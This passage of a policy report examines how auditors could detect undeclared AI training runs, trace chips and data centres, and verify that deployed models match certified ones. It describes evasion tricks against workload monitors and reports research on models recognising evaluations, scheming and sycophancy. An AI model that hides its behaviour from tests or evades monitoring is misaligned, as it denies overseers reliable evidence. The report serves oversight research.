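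Alder will probably offer an explanation for the missing hours, and some explanations are easy to check. If it claims to have mined cryptocurrency, anyone can verify the output almost instantly. If it claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations, the auditor can reasonably ask why an AI company would do that.

### Telling training from serving

Alder could also hide a training run by recording it as serving (answering users' requests). Workload classification means using physical readings to try to tell what kind of work a chip is doing.

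Training takes about three times as much computation per token as serving because it includes a backward pass through the model. In a large training run, the chips compute, exchange their adjustments and start again about once a second, so their power use rises and falls fairly regularly. Power use is much more irregular when chips serve requests from users. The way memory fills at the start of a job and the bursts of traffic between chips also help distinguish training from serving.

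In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well such clues work. Once a second, they sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were serving and 185 were other work such as scientific computing and video processing. They then used a classifier made of 400 decision trees to identify the training runs. It classified 98.2% of all runs correctly, detecting 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others.

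That false-alarm rate is a problem at scale. If 20,000 chips were only serving customers, about 600 of them would look like training chips at any moment. To reduce false alarms, a regulator can move the threshold, though it will then miss more real training, or flag only chips that look suspicious for hours.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier against deliberate evasion. Over five rounds, they designed disguises and retrained the classifier on them, ending with 20 families of disguise in 421 runs. Some runs slowed the chips down, some imitated cryptocurrency mining, and others mixed a little training into a lot of serving. The original classifier caught between 6% and 96% of the first round's disguises. After retraining, it caught every kind it had been trained on. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they withheld one family at a time from its training. Detection rates then fell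 below 90% for only five of the 20 families.

The classifier did worst when the evader knew how it worked. The evader could place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measurement windows, so that training filled less than half of each. It could also run a copy of the classifier and train only while the copy flagged nothing. Such tricks hid up to 94% of training from the fourth-round classifier. After retraining on some attacks of this type, the classifier still detected only 43% to 87% of those left out of the retraining.

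Detection worked much better when training was spread over several chips, with detection of unfamiliar disguises staying at 99.6% or above. The multi-chip case matters more for large models, which nobody can train on one chip. But the tests used at most eight chips at a time and the runs lasted less than three minutes on average, whereas a frontier run uses thousands of chips for months. The readings also come from the chip's own software, which a dishonest operator could alter. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their result conditional on readings that the operator can't change, signed transmission to the auditor, and a guarantee that the monitoring software is genuine.

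An outside sensor avoids much of this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and took about ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 AI models in training and serving, including workloads disguised in several ways. Their method distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy and withstood many of the disguises, though not all. Each recording lasted only five seconds and contained one kind of work. Because a cheating developer could start and finish a hidden job in the middle of a declared one, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses 23.4 hours of continuous recordings.

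Few operators would let an auditor put a probe on every chip, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what a single power meter for the whole building could detect. Their software tracks the rhythm of training in the power readings, even when it speeds up or slows down. If the operator hides nothing, the software detects at least 96% of training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

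Varying the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree was the only one of eight methods that hid training from the meter. It concealed up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the software still detected at least 87% of the runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this method also took 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

However, all the power data in that study came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector. One main job also used 90% of the simulated building's peak AI power. Alder's hidden run would use less than a fifth of its cluster, alongside training that Alder had declared, and the study does not show that a meter could detect it.

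Baker and colleagues consider workload classification too coarse to settle either search on its own. If Alder records its hidden training run as "small experiments" instead of serving, the classifier will correctly label it as training, which matches the record, and the auditor will not detect the deception. Recording a sample of the data that passes between chips could reveal much more, but the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign hardware around the chips. It would also be useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the key.

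### Searching for clusters that nobody declared

An auditor cannot meter a cluster she doesn't know exists, but she can start by tracing chips, since a large run needs thousands of them and each had a manufacturer and a first buyer. At 40% utilisation, about 2,900 H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so even a fairly small gap in the sales records could hide enough chips to train a model above the European threshold.

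In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest comparing customs records with the needs of declared data centres and having banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware. Buyers can evade these checks by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. Baker and colleagues would add physical checks on random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Even a perfect register would show only who owns each chip, not what it computes.

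A developer can avoid buying chips by renting them. Cloud companies' billing records are useful only if the name on the account can be traced to the real customer. Customer identification means establishing who owns and controls a business before renting it a large cluster, much as a bank does before opening an account. Without this check, three shell companies that each rent 1,000 chips look like three modest customers. Even with the check, a developer could openly rent from several cloud companies and stay below each one's reporting threshold. To detect this, each company would have to recognise training on its own chips, as Rahman and Tajdari point out, and someone would have to add up their reports.

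Chip location checks could show whether registered chips are still where they should be. A trusted server can send a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. This requires the manufacturer to have built a secret key into the chip that nobody can copy. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within five milliseconds proves that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may be congested, and a disconnected chip will not reply. The auditor would still know to ask about the chips whose replies were slow or missing.

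A large data centre is easy to see from above. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can see objects less than a metre across, including specialised cooling units, and that infrared cameras can detect the heat of a concealed site. An operator could respond by building underground or releasing the heat into a large body of water. Electricity records may reveal a large unexplained load, but an operator could put the data centre inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment is normal. Alder's 20,000 H100s would draw at most 14 megawatts. Even with cooling and other equipment added, a factory could plausibly use that much power.

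An inspection could show what is inside a suspicious building. Inspectors can count the chips, and if they also check the building's plans during construction, they can look for hidden rooms. But they need permission to enter and a reason to choose that building. They also won't be able to tell what the chips were used for before the inspection unless someone kept logs.

### Epoch AI's map

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* is an open database of large sites, updated on 23 November 2026. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through news, satellite images and its own earlier work. It then studies commercial images, building permits and company statements, and uses models to estimate each site's power, AI compute and cost.

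Cooling equipment is one of the main clues. The researchers count and measure the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power it can use. They told TechSpot that the result can vary by as much as a factor of two, depending on fan speed. If they estimate 100 megawatts for a site, the true figure might be 50, and that difference is more than three times what all of Alder's chips would draw. The Federation of American Scientists adds in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so outsiders would have trouble repeating that step.

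The map is good evidence about capacity but less useful for finding hidden sites, because news, permits and company statements mostly lead to projects whose owners are building openly. Someone hiding a data centre would avoid all three, so the researchers would have to find it from images alone.

### The turbines in Memphis

Aerial images of an AI data centre contradicted what officials said about how many of its gas turbines were running. xAI opened the site in South Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024 and installed 35 turbines to power it. Local officials said that only 15 were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which campaigned against the turbines, reported that thermal images showed nearly all of them in operation. The software developer Simon Willison, citing the *Guardian*, puts the number running at 33.

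The case concerned electrical power and pollution, not compute. The images did not show how many chips were inside or whether they were training a model. Local officials gave the false figure, so the images do not prove that xAI lied.

The images were convincing because the claim was easy to test. The officials had given a number, the turbines stood outdoors at a known address, and a running turbine is hot. A claim that a data centre trained no model above 10²⁵ FLOP has none of these advantages. Even in Memphis, the images could not show whether the turbines needed permits. A defender of the project argued that they did not, because temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit.

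The count also went out of date quickly. The Greater Memphis Chamber later announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* that the site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid and that about half of the operating turbines would remain for the second phase. Thermal cameras were useful again when xAI expanded to Southaven, Mississippi, where Floodlight used drone footage to document turbines for *'A different set of rules'*.

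### Shavit's chip logs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made the most ambitious proposal, which would combine the search for hidden runs with the search for hidden chips. AI chips would occasionally save a record of the model weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the transcript that matched each record. The two sides would then check, without exposing the developer's secrets, that the training described in the transcript would have produced those weights. Records that matched no honest transcript would point to an undeclared or falsely described run.

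Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If Alder's hidden run used its 8.75 million chip-hours evenly over the 100 days, it occupied about 3,650 of the 20,000 chips. Inspectors who picked 24 chips at random would have less than a 1% chance of missing all of those. If the run used only 200 chips, inspectors would have to check about 460 for the same confidence. These figures assume that every chip involved kept a usable record and that Alder gave the inspectors a complete list of its chips. Shavit therefore included monitoring of the supply chain, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

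Shavit presented the scheme as an outline with unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not even be able to locate them. The scheme would not detect models trained on those chips.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues still included chip logs among six approaches to verification, and noted that a limited open-source version of signed workload records existed. But they judged that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to withstand attacks by a determined state. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

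Some researchers have since turned to devices outside the chip. Kimpson and colleagues prefer a power meter because the auditor can control it without trusting the operator's hardware. However, a meter can suggest that training took place but cannot identify the model, so it lacks most of what made Shavit's scheme attractive.

### Objections and replies

A developer might divide a run among many sites, each too small to attract attention. Baker and colleagues agree that this makes inspections and satellite images less effective, and that decentralised training is becoming more successful. Chip tracking would still work, because dividing the run barely changes the number of chips it needs. Whistleblowers could also help, since more sites usually mean more staff. However, chip tracking would fail too if developers could train on thousands of ordinary consumer devices. A developer could also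 split a violation between an undeclared cluster and the unexplained hours of a declared one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit for each search at half the amount the rules are meant to catch.

Smuggled chips are harder to find because they are missing from the list inspectors sample from. Physical checks along the supply chain may reveal that chips have disappeared, but not where they went. Regulators would have to estimate how many are missing and accept that they cannot rule out a training run as large as those chips could support.

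Jurisdiction is the biggest limit on the direct methods. A government can buy satellite images of a foreign data centre without the host country's permission, but it needs that permission to send in inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep AI chips mainly in countries that cooperate, and making host governments responsible for reporting violations on their territory. A government that failed to report a large violation would then come under suspicion. This might work between parties to an agreement, but it would give the European Commission little help with a company in a country that has not joined one.

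Companies also have good reason to worry about intrusive checks, because power readings can reveal details of what a chip is running. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier research in which magnetic signals from a chip's power cables revealed the structure of its neural network. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the sensors and that trusted computers analyse the readings on site, so that little more than the conclusion leaves the site. Shavit's scheme would exempt personal computers, because monitoring every citizen's machine would be unacceptable even if it caught more training.

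Falling compute needs may be the most serious long-term difficulty. As methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, while chips become faster and more numerous. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit will hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and give society time to prepare before others can build similar ones cheaply. Meanwhile, the margin for error in compute accounting will shrink. If Alder could train its hidden model with half the compute, the run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, less than the 5 million that depend on a single assumption about how efficiently Kestrel's servers run.

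## When is a deployed model still the one that was certified?

Even an auditor who has found every large model that Alder trained can't be sure which one its customers are using. The outside laboratory tested Kestrel in May. Alder began selling a fine-tuned version in June and turned off the biology filter for business customers in August, but kept the same name. Whether the laboratory's finding still applies depends on how "the same model" is defined.

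### Weights, system or behaviour

In the narrowest sense, two models are the same if all their weights are identical. Anyone who holds both files can check this quickly. But identical weights can produce very different answers with different instructions or filters, so matching files don't guarantee that a test result still holds.

A stricter comparison covers the whole deployed system, not only the weights. If every part matches, the test result should still apply, but few hosted services stay unchanged for long.

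One can also compare behaviour instead of parts, and count two versions as the same if their answers to a set of questions differ by no more than an agreed tolerance. This is closest to what customers care about, but somebody has to choose the questions and the tolerance, and a model can still have changed in ways the questions don't cover.

| Change under an unchanged name | Tested weights still in use? | Why the old test may no longer apply |
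|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | The model may refuse more or fewer requests |
| Lower numerical precision | No | Rounding the weights saves memory but can cost accuracy |
| New hidden instructions | Yes | The model may discuss topics that it avoided during the test |
| A weaker filter | Yes | Requests that the filter used to block now reach the model |
| Automatic routing | Only for some requests | A model that nobody tested may be answering |
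| New tools | Yes | A model that could only describe an action may now carry it out |

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, counts only fine-tuning, reducing precision and similar operations as changes to the model. It treats instructions and tools as parts of the surrounding system. Some changes affect neither the model nor the surrounding system, such as moving the model to other chips that produce exactly the same output. This division is reasonable for a law about models, but Alder's business customers lost their protection in August without any change to the weights.

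The parts of a system can also depend on one another in ways that nobody has written down. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, give the example of an instruction that relies on the answer format of one version of a model. If the provider replaces the model, the service may get worse without crashing. Operators usually monitor delays and error rates, but they can't learn from these why the answers have changed.

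### Referential security

A security finding about ordinary software applies to an exact version that anyone can identify later, whereas an AI model's public name refers to whatever the provider is serving at the time. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue that evaluators should therefore establish which system a claim is about before anyone relies on the claim.

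Their definition uses an identifier, such as a model name or an endpoint, and a configuration, which includes everything that may materially affect the behaviour under test. The identifier is stable over a context (a period, a region or a group of users) if every request in that context reaches the same configuration. In symbols, r(i; c), the configuration that identifier i leads to on occasion c, must be the same for every c in the context C.

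A safety claim is "bound" if its identifier refers to the same model wherever and whenever people intend to use the claim. Otherwise it is "unbound". The laboratory's finding about Kestrel became unbound in June, when the name began to refer to different weights. The finding was still true of the May version, but customers could no longer get that version by requesting Kestrel. A bound claim can still be false if the model was tested carelessly.

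Ristea and Mavroudis describe three uses for stable identifiers. One is to let researchers repeat one another's experiments. If one team finds that Kestrel refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a second team later finds 80%, they can't tell without a stable identifier whether one of them made a mistake or Alder changed the model in between.

Auditors need criteria for whether a deployed model is still the one that was certified, so that they know how long a finding lasts. An auditor often tests a model before release, and the public then relies on her finding for the released version. The finding stands if she can confirm that the configuration is unchanged, but if it has changed, she has to test again.

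Customers need ways to compare deployments when several companies offer the same model. A hosting company may run an openly available model at lower precision to save money, or remove its safeguards, and still use the original name. The host's customers learn little from a test of the original unless they can establish that the two deployments match.

OpenAI has offered something close to such an identifier. Its older interface returns a code with each answer, described in its documentation as identifying the configuration that served the request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 codes. Requests to gpt-4.1 returned 223 different codes. Even gpt-4o-2024-05-13, a dated version that researchers commonly treat as frozen, returned 37, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of its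 answers.

The dated model did not necessarily behave in 37 different ways. OpenAI has not published what the code covers, and a new code might reflect only different hardware. By Ristea and Mavroudis's definition, an identifier fails only if the configurations differ materially, which the codes can't establish. But the code changes so often that an auditor can't use it to confirm that a model is unchanged. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and doesn't include it in its newer interface.

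### The cost to a provider that patches often

Ristea and Mavroudis see two expensive options when auditors can't tell whether a system has changed. Auditors can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, or everyone can treat each answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system. Attestation, in which the provider's hardware signs a statement of what it ran, would avoid both, but the provider would have to pay for suitable chips, engineering work and a system for managing the signing keys.

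They don't estimate how much work this would take for a provider that updates its service frequently, but a rough calculation suggests that it could be a great deal. Suppose Alder adjusts a filter every week, and a thorough evaluation takes 20 business days, which the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary. By the time the evaluators finish, Alder has changed the system four times. Testing all 52 versions from one year would take 1,040 working days, or a full year's work for four teams.

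A strict rule could also make the product less safe. If someone discovers a way around Alder's filter, Alder should fix it the same day, but the fix would void its certificate, which gives Alder a reason to wait.

A certificate could instead list the changes that the provider may make without a new test. The AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems, where a change is a "substantial modification" only if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered a similar approach for general-purpose models, in which the provider would work out in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon. A list of permitted changes would therefore work better for moving a model to new servers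 than for changing its weights.

### o3, GPT-4o and Grok

A published score for OpenAI's o3 belonged to a different version from the one customers received. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI on puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines, evaluated o3 in December 2024, before its release. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the model scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI-1 test within the leaderboard's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

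OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it left seven of the 100 puzzles unanswered, and ARC Prize marked these as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60%. At high effort it answered just 37 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

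The gap doesn't show that OpenAI deceived anyone. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, had less computation available for each answer, and was tuned for chat and products. The preview's training data had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while OpenAI did not train the released version on it directly. Some of the drop therefore reflects differences in computation and training, and nobody can say how much would remain under equal conditions.

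For about four months, the ARC-AGI-1 scores attached to the name "o3" described a system that customers never received, so the effect on readers was much the same as if OpenAI had hidden the change. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reported the 25% that OpenAI announced in December on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That score also came from the earlier system, so buyers had no good reason to assume that the released one would match it.

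In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that OpenAI traced the problem to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed the update within four days. OpenAI evidently didn't intend the model to flatter users, but it hadn't announced the update or changed the model's name, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

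Users noticed that change because it affected ordinary conversation, but other changes show up only in tests. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an earlier measurement in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. A drop on one kind of question may mean that the model lost an ability or only that it answers differently, but either would have caused a problem for a customer whose software depended on those answers.

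When a model causes harm, regulators also need to know which version was responsible. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, a model from xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a group of American state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem. Without identifying both versions, an investigator can't run the same requests on them to see whether the fix worked.

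### When European law sees a new model

Under European law, the June version of Kestrel is still the same model. In its guidelines, the European Commission dates the start of a model's life from its large pre-training run, in which it acquires its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of that life. Alder could fine-tune Kestrel every month for years without legally creating a new model.

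Treating the versions as one model in law helps regulators, because Alder can't escape its duties by claiming that the version on sale is a different model from the one it documented. It must keep the documentation up to date and keep assessing systemic risks for as long as the model exists. But versions that are legally the same model can behave differently, so a customer can't tell from the legal classification whether the laboratory's May finding still applies.

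Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if its changes are significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Kestrel, which was trained with 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that threshold is 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the threshold never applies to the original provider.

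A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must use a substitute threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If Alder keeps Kestrel's compute secret, a company that modifies Kestrel therefore becomes a provider after using roughly a tenth of the compute otherwise required. Its duties cover only the modification, but because Kestrel is a model with systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess the risks of its version.

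The Commission acknowledges that few modifications come near a third of the original compute. It describes the rule as mainly forward-looking and says it may change. The guidelines are also not binding, and the Commission will judge significant change case by case, in the reading of *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge.

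Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. The extra training behind OpenAI's o1 and the training that teaches a model which answers people prefer both change how a model answers. Each took far less than a third of the original compute, according to estimates by Epoch AI and by Erben and colleagues. If another company had carried out Kestrel's entire reinforcement-learning stage, it would have used 31% of the main run's compute and stayed just below the threshold.

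Using a model for a new purpose can also bring new duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a system designed for a harmless use may enter the high-risk category when someone repurposes it.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed. Testers could first give the original and altered models a level in each of four cognitive domains, according to how difficult the tasks are that each can solve. They would then add up the differences:

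distance = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Here C is the original model's level in a domain and C′ is the altered model's. If the levels change from 4, 3, 5 and 2 to 4, 3.5, 5 and 1.5, the distance is 1. The formula uses absolute differences, so a gain in one domain can't cancel a loss in another.

Successive changes in the same direction also add up, so two updates that each raise the same level by 0.5 give a total distance of 1. To measure this total, a regulator would have to compare each update with the certified version. If it compared each update only with the previous version, a developer could change the model a great deal in small steps.

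The other method compares answers question by question. On a multiple-choice test, two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement one would expect from two independent models with the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than two independent models would show. Suppose both versions of Kestrel get 80% of four-option questions right but give different answers to 10% of the questions. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. Their actual agreement is 90%, so CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71.

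Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer comparing capability levels, because breadth defines a general-purpose model and no practical set of questions could cover all its uses. But that method would probably miss the change to Kestrel, because Alder's fine-tuning made the model more willing to answer chemistry questions without making it better at chemistry. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they suggest adding a profile of tendencies in future work. Comparing individual answers could reveal the change to Kestrel if the auditor thought to include the kind of chemistry questions that the May version refused.

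They leave policymakers to set the threshold for a "new" model. Because full testing is slow and expensive, they also suggest predicting the change in behaviour from simpler quantities, such as the computation and data used in fine-tuning, once experiments have shown how well this works. The Commission's one-third rule is a prediction of this kind, but it is based on an expectation that a modification this large will change the model significantly.

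### When the model recognises the test

A certificate can be misleading even if the provider changes nothing. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A model with this ability may behave better during tests than with customers, or hide what it can do. It may also behave worse during tests if it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The probability that a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude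 Opus 4.6 had the highest figure, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

The exact ranking is less certain because every model, regardless of developer, rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. The identity of the writer explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this. They measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't establish that the models think about it unprompted or act on it.

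Models' written reasoning gives some evidence that they consider whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. A low rate is not reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple statistical classifier could use it to distinguish test prompts from real ones with accuracy well above chance.

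Experiments by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research suggest that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for models that pretend to be well behaved while pursuing other aims. The researchers then trained two models to avoid covert actions. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the rate of such actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models also mentioned being in a test more often. That rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini, and the researchers think this probably explains part of the improvement.

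Researchers edited the models' written reasoning to insert or remove remarks such as "This might be an alignment test", and the rate of covert actions changed. Models can produce such remarks without training specifically for safety. In an experimental OpenAI run aimed only at improving capabilities, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. If Kestrel recognised 80% of its tests and behaved perfectly in them, but broke the rules in 10% of all other cases, the laboratory would measure a violation rate of 2%. Customers would see a rate close to 10% from the same weights and system.

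The laboratory could reduce this risk by measuring how easily Kestrel recognises each test and publishing the result with its finding. It could also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its use after release. If the model recognises most of the tests, a low violation rate is weak evidence of how it will treat customers, and the laboratory may have to withhold its finding. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

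## Can outside testers tell which model a service is running?

Customers can't inspect Alder's servers to see whether they still run the Kestrel that the laboratory tested. But they, or an auditor acting for them, can send questions to the endpoint and compare its answers with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the model the provider claims to run. Statistical tests of this kind cost little and have found many endpoints whose answers don't match the claimed model's, but they are much less useful for finding out why.

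### Names and exam scores

Asking a model what it is reveals little about which version is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put such questions 500 times each to several openly available models and to copies of them at lower numerical precision. The answers contained at most the model's family name and developer. Answers about size or precision were correct less than 5% of the time. The provider also writes the model's hidden instructions, and a one-line instruction to claim another identity made the answers much less reliable.

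Benchmark scores are weak evidence too. The questions are usually public, so a dishonest provider can recognise them and send them to the genuine model. Even if it doesn't, different models can get similar scores. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that sold access to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini but gave answers resembling those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the genuine GPT-4o mini scores 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9%. To see a clear gap, an auditor would need a harder test, such as competition mathematics, where the scores are 14.4% and 3.3%.

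A classifier trained to recognise each model's style does better on some comparisons. In earlier research, such classifiers identified the right model about 98% of the time among unrelated models and about 80% of the time among larger and smaller models of one series. But when Cai and colleagues used them to tell models from their own lower-precision copies, accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing.

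### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models choose each token partly at random, so even an honest endpoint will rarely repeat the reference model's answer word for word. An auditor therefore has to compare patterns across many answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a two-sample problem, testing whether a set of answers from the reference model and a set from the endpoint could have come from the same source.

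The main task uses 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a 100-character fragment from a Wikipedia article in one of five languages. With about ten answers per prompt, the auditor has about 250 answers from each side, all produced with the same settings.

The auditor then compares the answers two at a time, using a measure of similarity called the Hamming kernel:

k(y, y′) = number of positions at which y and y′ have the same token

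"Red green blue" and "red green grey" agree at two positions, so k is 2. Answers to different prompts count as 0. From these comparisons the auditor calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two piles:

MMD = average k within the reference pile + average k within the endpoint's pile − 2 × average k between the piles

The distance is the average agreement between pairs of reference answers, plus the average agreement between pairs of endpoint answers, minus twice the average agreement between mixed pairs, which take one answer from each set. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If the averages were instead 12, 14 and 10 matching positions, the distance would be 12 + 14 − 20 = 6.

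To find out whether a distance of 6 is large, the auditor can shuffle all 500 answers, split them into two random groups of 250, and calculate the distance again. Any distance between random groups is due to chance. If she repeats this 1,000 times and only four of the shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.004. At a significance level of 1%, she reports a difference whenever the p-value is below 0.01, and will wrongly flag about one in 100 endpoints that do run the reference model. For their main results, Gao and colleagues replaced the shuffling with new pairs of samples from the reference model, which takes more samples but can make the test more sensitive.

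In simulations with 250 answers per side and a 5% significance level, the median detection rate was 77.4% across changes such as lower precision and hidden watermarks. The test nearly always detected a completely different model. It also detected fine-tuning that consisted of a single pass through 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. If the laboratory had kept Kestrel's answers from May, this kind of test might well have revealed the June version.

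The test rarely detected some changes. It flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely more often than it flagged a model that was served as declared. The Hamming kernel also misses some differences between models, because it uses only how often each token appears at each position. If one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, they never give the same answer, but the distance between them is zero.

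### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints where nine providers served four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at two common levels of precision, and an endpoint failed only if it matched neither. Eleven of the 31 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

At a significance level of 1%, chance alone would produce 31 × 0.01 = 0.31 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 27% chance of at least one false alarm and a less than one in 100 trillion chance of eleven or more. The real false alarm rate was probably lower than 1%, because an endpoint failed only if at least half of ten repeated tests flagged it.

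Perplexity's four endpoints failed on every set of prompts. Its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights for that model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, is. The answers also varied less than they should have, which could come from changed settings as easily as from changed weights. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed optimisations that alter a model's answers. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that no provider saw the results before publication.

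False alarms become a bigger problem when an auditor tests many endpoints. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 of them every week at the 1% significance level, 20 are not running the declared model, and the test detects 15 of those. It will also wrongly flag about ten of the other 980, so two out of every five alarms are false. Retesting the flagged endpoints on fresh answers removes nearly all the false alarms, since an endpoint running the declared model would fail two independent tests only once in 10,000 attempts.

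### Later surveys

Audits have since become cheaper and broader. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of 104 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing providers of the same open models. The audit asked each endpoint 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each, and cost $7.20 in total. It compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model on the same day, and corrected the results to limit the expected share of false alarms among the endpoints it flagged. This comparison is useful when nobody has a trusted copy of the model, but it would miss a change that all the providers had made.

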